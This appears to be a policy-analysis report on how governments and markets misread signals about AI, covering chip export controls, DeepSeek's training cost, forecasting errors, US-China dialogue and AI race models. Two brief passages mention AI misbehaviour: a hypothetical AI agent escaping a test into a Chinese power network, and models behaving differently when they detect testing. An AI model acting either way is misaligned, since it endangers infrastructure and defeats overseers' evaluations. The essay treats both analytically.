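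The insult was probably not the only cause. China already wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, and its internet regulator had publicly questioned whether the H20 contained hidden security flaws. The report about the leaders' feelings relied on unnamed sources. The remarks may have changed the timing of China's response, or given an argument to officials who already opposed the purchases.

American policy has since both loosened and tightened. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. This undercut Lutnick's assurance that China would get only inferior products. In November 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described a new rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used such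 data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Washington Sun reported in December that Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

A Chinese official could read the H200 decision as goodwill, as a way to raise money or as another attempt to create dependence. The November rule makes goodwill less likely but doesn't rule out the other two.

### "Democratic AI"

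A phrase can be welcome to one partner and awkward for another even when both believe the speaker means it. *Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, examines this problem in its case study of American efforts to promote AI that respects democratic values. The message was useful for governments that already shared those values, because it gave them a common purpose and distinguished American technology from Chinese surveillance systems.

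In March 2023, the week of its second Summit for Democracy, the United States supported the summit's speeches with some action. President Biden restricted the government's use of commercial spyware, and ten other governments joined a statement against its misuse. The restriction took away a tool that American agencies might have wanted, so it was better evidence of sincerity than the speeches.

But when countries are divided into democracies and autocracies, some useful partners also learn that they are on the wrong side. The United States did not invite Singapore, a close security partner with an active AI policy, to the first summit in 2021. A government in that position might reasonably wonder whether American cooperation on AI would eventually come with political conditions. Critics could also point to American police forces that had arrested innocent people after faulty facial recognition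 matches.

CSET treats the loss of partners as a risk, but the size of the loss is hard to measure. A government that dislikes the language can ignore it and keep cooperating on chips or safety tests, and it seldom has a reason to complain publicly. American officials would therefore have heard mostly from governments that liked the language, and could easily have overestimated how well it was received.

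The Trump administration has put much less emphasis on democracy. In May 2025 it announced a plan for a huge AI data centre complex in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy. That probably reassured partners who had disliked the talk of democratic AI. It also gave governments that had taken that talk seriously reason to think the commitment was only one administration's, rather than that of the United States.

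### When calls for caution look like collusion

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

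The leaders' statements could reassure people who worry that competition is pushing companies to take risks. A company that slowed down alone would let rivals catch up, so its willingness to slow is more believable if its rivals say they are willing too. But customers pay for better models, and competition makes companies deliver them, so rivals who all want to improve their products more slowly may look like a cartel to customers.

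The two audiences also ask different questions. One wants to know whether the companies really think AI is dangerous, and the other whether they have made a secret deal. Similar statements from several rivals are evidence of both possibilities, because companies would be likely to make them if they shared a fear or if they had a deal. Someone who heard the interviews could correctly become more confident of both.

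In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging collusion must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour, because competitors often act alike for their own separate reasons. Public statements by themselves are therefore fairly weak evidence of collusion. The disagreement between Amodei and Altman over the exemption weakens that evidence a little further, though companies could agree to slow down and still disagree about how to make that legal.

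Amodei's request for government permission to discuss a slowdown with rivals can also be read in two ways. It could show that his company wants to obey the law, but a suspicious customer might take it as an admission that such discussions would otherwise be illegal. The first reading is more plausible, since a company with a secret agreement would be unwise to draw the government's attention to it.

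In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on AI and competition law. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without guidance, a company's lawyers may tell its leaders to avoid joint statements about slowing down. Each company would then have to promise restraint separately, and none could show that its rivals would do the same.

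## How does missing technical context lead officials to misjudge AI capabilities?

An audience can also misread a signal because it knows too little about the technology. CSET's warning that officials may lack this context depends on three premises:

- Signals of capability, such as test scores and prices, need interpretation.
- Interpreting them takes knowledge specific to the technology.
- Officials often lack that knowledge.

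Even an AI model's developers have to test it to find out what it can do. To know what a high score on a test proves, an observer has to estimate how often a weak model would get the same score. Without that estimate, the observer can't calculate a likelihood ratio and can only guess how much weight to give the score.

The second premise is true of only some mistakes. It takes an engineer to judge whether a company could have trained a model as cheaply as it claims, but any careful reader can notice that the company left out some of its costs. CSET adds that some areas of technology allow clearer signals than others, so an official who is good at interpreting missile tests may be no better than anyone else at interpreting AI demonstrations.

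The evidence for the third premise is patchy. CNAS's *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* (2020) described officials as lacking AI literacy, but many have worked with AI since then. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed national security practitioners, who agreed that the American government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. An official may therefore understand AI well and still have no way to check a company's claims. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, reports that 93% of the 111 respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the results can't show how much a typical official knows.

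Even if all three premises hold, officials who know they lack technical context can ask someone, so the gap does little harm. Most of the mistakes below involve figures that seem to need no explanation.

### Mistaking a score for a fielded system

Developers usually report a model's abilities as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to discount these scores. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, models could often name the faulty file from the bug description alone. They succeeded much more often on projects in the test than on other projects, which suggests that they had memorised parts of the test. Leaked solutions and weak checks may have inflated scores on such tests severalfold.

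Suppose a test has 100 problems and the solutions to 60 of them are online. A model that has memorised those 60 solutions and can solve 10 of the other 40 problems scores 70%. On new problems it would score 25%.

An accurately reported test score can also mislead officials, because a fielded system usually has to get many things right in a row. If a military planning tool must complete ten steps and has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it will finish the job only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. An official who sees a 90% test score may think the tool is nearly ready when it would fail at most jobs, and may then dismiss a rise to 99% as a small improvement, although it makes the tool usable.

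Officials who lack technical context can also misread demonstrations. Some Chinese strategists concluded from AlphaGo's victory that AI could help commanders in war, but Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board.

### Mistaking the public model for the best one

Companies test models for weeks or months before releasing them, and hold some back longer. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 emerged during tests of unreleased models, so anyone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI by their public products would have underestimated the companies.

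Even specialists can work from an out-of-date figure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and asked what length of task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best published result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours.

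On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had announced the model almost two weeks before the survey opened, but had released it only to selected partners. More than four-fifths of the progress that experts expected by December had therefore already happened when they began answering. They may well have known that Mythos existed, but the figure they started from was for a weaker model.

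Officials can also overcorrect. Once they accept that companies have better models than the ones they have released, they can imagine a secret model with almost any ability, and no public test will prove them wrong.

### Counting AI like missiles

Officials with a background in arms control may look for something to count. War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and comparatively easy to observe and identify. In the late 1950s many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and by 1961 satellite photographs had helped correct them.

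The nearest equivalent in AI is counting advanced chips, which has some value because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. But better software can get more out of the same chips, companies can rent chips in another country, and a trained model can be copied in hours, whereas each new missile has to be built. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its chips are being used to plan attacks or to recommend films.

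American officials ran into this problem in October 2022, when they restricted chip exports partly according to how fast the chips exchanged data with each other. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay under the limit, and the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote software that worked well despite the slower connections, so the chip was still good enough to train a leading model. The United States dropped that measure a year after introducing it and blocked the H800 too.

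### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released a language model called V3 in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) stated that training took 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time. The company had 2,048 of these chips, which would have needed about 57 days to do the work. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and stated that this excluded its earlier research and its experiments on designs, algorithms and data.

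On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built by training V3 further to reason through problems. R1 made the company famous, and many people then took V3's $5.6 million as the cost of the whole achievement. The table compares some of the reactions with what the evidence supported.

| Audience | Conclusion | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Leading models might need far less spending on chips | One training run was cheap |
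| President Trump | A "wakeup call" about Chinese competition | China had a strong model, which anyone could download and test |
| Chinese commentators | American chip restrictions had failed | DeepSeek did well with American chips designed to meet an earlier version of the restrictions |
| Xu Bingjun, a Chinese defence analyst | Advanced AI could be trained on consumer-grade hardware | V3's training took 2,048 data-centre chips |

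According to Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app*, the sell-off among major AI firms exceeded $1 trillion. Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* blames a bad comparison between DeepSeek's training cost figure and those from other labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also mentioned $100 million for current models, but neither had explained what the number included. If they were counting failed runs, salaries or data, their figures and DeepSeek's measured different things.

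The low figure was plausible for a single run. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) in use and each token (a fragment of text). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all its parameters for every token would have taken about 18 times as many operations.

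*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar calculation and predicted 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It estimated the cost at only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing. DeepSeek did save money, but this didn't contradict what engineers already knew about the cost of training.

DeepSeek in effect sent two signals. By publishing V3 and R1 for anyone to run, it gave strong evidence of what they could do, since users would soon have noticed if the models were weak. The cost figure was weaker evidence because outsiders could check whether it was plausible but not whether it was true. Much of the public discussion focused on the cost.

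Some Chinese military writers also made technical mistakes. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes a study claiming that DeepSeek's model was about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and so could run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 needs 671 gigabytes, far more than a small drone's computer could hold. Experts at an artillery academy reportedly thought R1 was too big for small autonomous platforms and preferred the "more compact" V3, but the two models are the same size. They may have meant one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, which are also much less capable.

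Other Chinese researchers were more careful, warning of unstable recommendations, including over-aggressive choices of target, and of tests too small to support firm conclusions. Over six months in 2025, military buyers requested tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement notices, on a platform that publishes about 25,000 notices a day. Those notices show demand but aren't evidence that the tools work. Some of the exaggeration may not have come from ignorance, since writers who wanted funding had a reason to make DeepSeek sound impressive.

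Later evidence confirmed that $5.6 million was a small part of DeepSeek's spending. heise online reported in *DeepSeek* that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. But it would also be a mistake to treat $1.6 billion as the price of V3, because the servers did other work before and after V3, and buying a machine costs far more than using it for two months. At $30,000 each, for example, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million to buy.

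In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost only $294,000, which again covered training but not the research behind it. Nvidia had already recovered by then, and was worth $4 trillion by July. Cheaper training had not destroyed demand for its chips, perhaps partly because companies used the savings to train and run more models.

Anyone who read DeepSeek's caveat, expert or not, could have avoided the main error in January 2025. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a technical blog post, first described the cited numbers as "not yet true". Its writer later clarified that this was mostly about the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had been open about what it left out. Technical knowledge mattered more for judging how large the omitted costs were.

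### Huawei's phone chip

A working product can mislead in a similar way, because it shows that a company can make something but not in what quantity. In August 2023 Huawei, a Chinese company under heavy American sanctions, began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's main chip with a 7-nanometre process. The American government had tried to keep Chinese manufacturers from reaching that level.

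The phone went on sale while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Several members of Congress treated the phone as evidence that the controls had failed and demanded an end to all technology exports to both companies. Raimondo told Congress in September that there was no evidence China could make such chips "at scale".

The important point was how many chips SMIC could make. It could not buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it had to pass each wafer, the disc that manufacturers cut into chips, through older machines more times. This can work, but it is slow and expensive and ruins more chips.

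People who had dismissed the Mate 60 Pro as a stunt were also wrong, because Huawei soon showed that it could get enough chips for phones. In early 2024 it shipped more smartphones in China than any other company, according to the research firm Canalys.

But AI chips are larger than phone chips, so they are more likely to contain a flaw. Suppose a phone chip has a 70% chance of having no flaws. If flaws occur at random, the chance for an AI chip six times as large is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Manufacturers can make some faulty chips usable by switching off the damaged parts, but the difference remains large.

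Huawei's phone was good evidence of SMIC's skill, but officials could infer little from it about China's supply of AI chips. Even Huawei's AI chips were not always evidence of what Chinese factories could do, because in 2024 TechInsights found a component made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company, inside one of them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but warned against complacency because China was catching up quickly.

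### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

Knowing more about AI may reduce mistakes in judging it, but perhaps not steadily. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would come closer to trusting it the right amount. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, while algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

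They tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After each answer, most received a suggestion, sometimes wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The table shows the estimated chance of switching after an AI suggestion.

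| Measure of background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but it is unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little". In the raw data, switching peaked among people with an average background. The statistical model for the combined measure also adjusts for age, education and other differences. Based on its published coefficients, the peak is at about 0.42 on the index, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the results for the most knowledgeable rest on very little data.

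Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the AI well. The figures in the table count all switches, so they measure reliance more directly than bias. Participants followed an AI with "extensive testing and training" only 1.7 percentage points more often than one still in testing.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They found that the cadets were less prone to both errors than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets' AI knowledge scores were nearly twice as high.

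This supports the idea that context helps, although the comparison has weaknesses. The cadets volunteered, the public sample came from nine countries, and the public had answered at least 22 months earlier, before many people had much experience with chatbots. Cadets are also not yet officers, let alone senior officials. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

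Both experiments tested whether people take an AI system's advice, which differs from judging how good a rival's AI is. They are most relevant to officials who use AI themselves and may judge foreign systems by that experience.

A study of officials' general judgement suggests that technical ignorance is only part of the problem. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 estimates by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Nobody can learn much about a technology or a foreign country in that time, so at least some of the error came from overconfidence rather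 than missing facts.

### Experts misjudge AI too

Officials' lack of expertise may not matter much if experts also get AI wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is the best test of this objection. In 2022, 169 people made forecasts on many subjects. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The table shows the chances they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

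| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

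Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts assigned the actual results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. This suggests that technical context helped but wasn't enough. The evidence is thin, because all four results depended on the same advances in language models, so a forecaster who missed one would probably miss the rest. Across all the questions that had been settled, including those on other subjects, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate.

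The same forecasters overestimated progress in other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Their errors on AI therefore don't seem to come from a general caution about new technology.

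Experts have underestimated progress in mathematics by an even wider margin. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematicians were surprised too. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* describes how Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician, conceded a bet he had made in 2025 that AI would not soon write papers worthy of a leading journal.

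Experts can tell officials a lot about what a new AI signal proves, but much less about where the technology will be in five years. Specialists quickly noticed the limits of DeepSeek's cost figure, for example, even though many had not expected a Chinese company to come so close to the best American models.

Forecasts by people with a stake in the answer were more accurate than signalling theory might suggest. Todd finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18. Officials had good reason to discount these statements, which were close to cheap talk because the leaders benefit when investors expect fast progress. But an official who ignored them completely would have done worse than one who allowed for delays. Todd had some stake in this conclusion, having argued publicly in 2025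 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, but scored several of those earlier predictions as too slow.

A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described AI overtaking humans within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its predicted pace. They later raised their estimate to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that another group's forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on companies' revenue.

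### Do officials overrate or underrate AI?

No public study seems to compare officials' estimates of AI capabilities with the facts, so the evidence is indirect. Officials probably underestimate the general pace of AI progress. Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated it, and the public expects even slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2037, while the median expert expected it by 2030. Most officials probably know more than the public and less than the experts, and both groups' forecasts have been too slow.

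When a rival makes a striking announcement, people seem more likely to overrate its capabilities than to underrate them. Some people mistook DeepSeek's training run for a whole research programme and Huawei's phone for a whole chip industry. Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to believing false statements. None of Friedman's evidence was about AI, but if the finding carries over, officials will tend to believe in foreign capabilities that don't exist.

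The famous cases may exaggerate how often officials overreact, because overreactions get more news coverage than missed signals. DeepSeek's V3 report, which included the cost figure, had been public for a month before the markets fell. During that month, most officials and investors gave the model little attention, though it deserved more.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and national income by now. AI test scores rose faster than experts expected, but an official who inferred from them that AI would already have transformed the economy would have overrated it. The foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warns that, in defence, people may similarly treat AI as a war-winning weapon in one area and dismiss it in another.

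Underrating the technology itself is still the better-documented error, and busy officials are especially likely to make it because their knowledge goes out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows eightfold in 21 months. An official whose knowledge was accurate 21 months ago but has not been updated would think the best systems can handle a one-hour task when they can now handle one that takes a full working day.

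## What reduces misreading, and at what cost?

An official with outdated knowledge of AI can ask a specialist for a briefing, but it is harder to find out how a foreign government would interpret a pause or an export ban, or whether a company's account of its own tests is true. Governments, scholars and companies have proposed several remedies, but researchers have tested hardly any of them.

### Tabletop exercises

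CSET's main recommendation is to include costly signals in dialogues with allies and rivals and in tabletop exercises, where participants play decision makers in an invented crisis while organisers tell them how events unfold. CSET hopes these exercises and dialogues will help countries "clarify assumptions" and agree on how to communicate in a crisis.

Crisis simulations could correct a sender's false beliefs about how others will interpret its signals. For example, a team playing the United States might switch off its AI targeting software to calm a crisis, and the team playing China might conclude that the software had failed or that the Americans had something better. When the teams compare notes afterwards, both learn why the signal was misread, which governments seldom do after a real crisis.

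Americans who role-play Chinese officials bring American assumptions to the role. Real Chinese officials would know what alarms them, but they would have a reason to hide it, because a rival could use that knowledge to go as far as possible without provoking them. Allies can be more frank with each other, but they are also less likely to fight over a misunderstanding.

No public study seems to have measured whether exercises about AI make officials better at interpreting a rival. Older war games suggest some caution, because leaders may not act on the results. In the Sigma II game of September 1964, American officials and officers found that bombing North Vietnam would probably not make it give in, but President Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign the next year. Exercises can also alarm outsiders. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in the exercise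 Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

### Shared glossaries

Chinese and American scholars have produced a glossary of AI terms through the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. A glossary is meant to stop two sides from using the same word for different things, or different words for the same thing.

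The announcements of a new US-China dialogue on AI in September 2026 show how easily audiences can misread a signal. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, but researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A reader who took the researchers' meaning might think the two governments had agreed to discuss only such systems, and not, for example, a drone that misidentifies a ship.

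A glossary wouldn't have prevented this mismatch, because each government knew what the other meant and preferred its own term. Scholars' definitions also can't stop a diplomat from choosing a vague phrase on purpose. There seems to be no public evidence that the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary has reduced misunderstanding between the two countries' officials. The five recognised nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, with China leading the work, and their relations still got much worse. But a glossary takes little effort to produce, and it could at least help interpreters and junior officials avoid accidental errors.

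### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials first talked about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round. They discussed AI again in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

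Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The channel could help if one side mistook an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese electricity company's network. Chinese defenders would see an American intrusion, but they could learn from a quick warning that it was unintended.

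However, a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same warning, so the warning alone does little to show that the intrusion was unintended. It would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything and explained how to stop the intrusion, because sending such a warning would ruin a deliberate attack.

Few details about the channel are public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced whether the November round took place or whether anyone had used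 the channel.

Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to investigate the attack. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Some analysts think Beijing worries that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

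We have some reason to expect better this time. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Katagiri and Min found that private Soviet threats worried the White House more than public ones, which suggests that officials would take a private message seriously.

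Three American specialists discussed what the dialogue could achieve at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan favoured technical exchanges, for instance on how to contain models during tests. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it was too early for arms control because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data they would need to negotiate. He thought common standards and guidelines were more realistic.

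### Government tests and independent audits

Testing by government institutes can help officials check company claims that they would otherwise have to accept or reject on trust. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The two institutes and Singapore's also ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the scores. An official who knows this will give less weight to a difference of a point or two between models.

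It is still unclear whether officials who read these reports judge AI more accurately. Sheehan also pointed out that some systems may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If so, a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it appears, no matter who ran it.

Governments that test AI models also have interests in the results. In September 2025 the American testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that they performed worse than leading American ones and that it was much easier to get them to obey malicious requests. Officials could have used that information in January, when DeepSeek became famous. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance, which gave foreign readers a reason to suspect propaganda. A test run jointly by American and Chinese experts would be harder to dismiss,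 since each side would object to errors that favoured the other. Neither government seems to have announced one.

An independent audit lets an outsider confirm or correct a company's claims about itself. The best evidence on audits comes from a pollution experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. They studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some randomly chosen factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

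Smoke is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so auditors of AI may honestly disagree more often. But they would face the same temptation to please whoever hires them. When the audits required by Illinois begin in 2028, their value will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors.

A law can also fail to produce many audits. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish independent bias audits. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found only 18 audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

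### What openness gives away

The trade-off CSET points out between openness and security also applies to these remedies. An incident alert may reveal which safeguard failed, and a detailed test for dangerous abilities may teach others how to elicit them. Giving auditors access to a model's weights also gives thieves another target.

Sheehan's proposal to discuss how to contain models carries less risk, because each country benefits if the other's models stay contained. Chan's idea of starting with public information is even safer. Each side would learn few new facts but could find out which incidents the other considers serious.

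Coordination has drawbacks too. A message that a government and its companies both repeat can look like propaganda, and one that rival companies repeat can look like collusion, as in the lawsuit of September 2026. Both problems are smaller if each sender publishes its own evidence in its own words, which also makes the signals more independent.

### Can better information make a race more dangerous?

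Openness may also be harmful even if everyone believes what they hear and nobody steals anything. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

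Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chose complete safety, the other team could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.8. The leader would then cut its own, and both would keep cutting until the leader's safety level was 0.2 and the other team's was 0. The leader would win, with an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

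If teams know only their own capabilities, strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams take more risks, but they win only if their rivals are weak too. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
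|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability between 0 and 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Making capabilities public doubles the risk in the first row but reduces it in the second, because a less hostile team that can see it is behind has more reason to let the leader win safely. In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but real developers usually know something about theirs.

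### When openness is safer

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the older model's assumption that the highest score always wins. Because real research involves luck, the paper adds a measure of "decisiveness", which determines how much a higher score improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20.

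Their argument then runs as follows:

1. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety hardly improves a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful whatever they know.
2. As decisiveness rises, cutting safety becomes more tempting and the risk generally grows.
3. Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. Rivals who discover a wide gap compete less, while rivals who discover a narrow one cut safety to win.
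4. At moderate decisiveness the first effect is stronger. Luck gives close rivals less reason to cut safety, but a state that knows only its own weakness still gambles, so public information is safer.
5. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, close races become so dangerous that it can be safer for states not to know each other's capabilities.

In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer until decisiveness reached 6. A race at that level is very decisive: a state that abandoned all safety could raise its chance of winning against an equally capable, completely careful rival from 50% to over 99%. The threshold would change under other assumptions.

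The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty fell, the United States spent far more on the bomb and accepted more risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare four historical cases.

| What rivals knew | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
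|---|---|---|
| Their own capabilities | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Each other's capabilities | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

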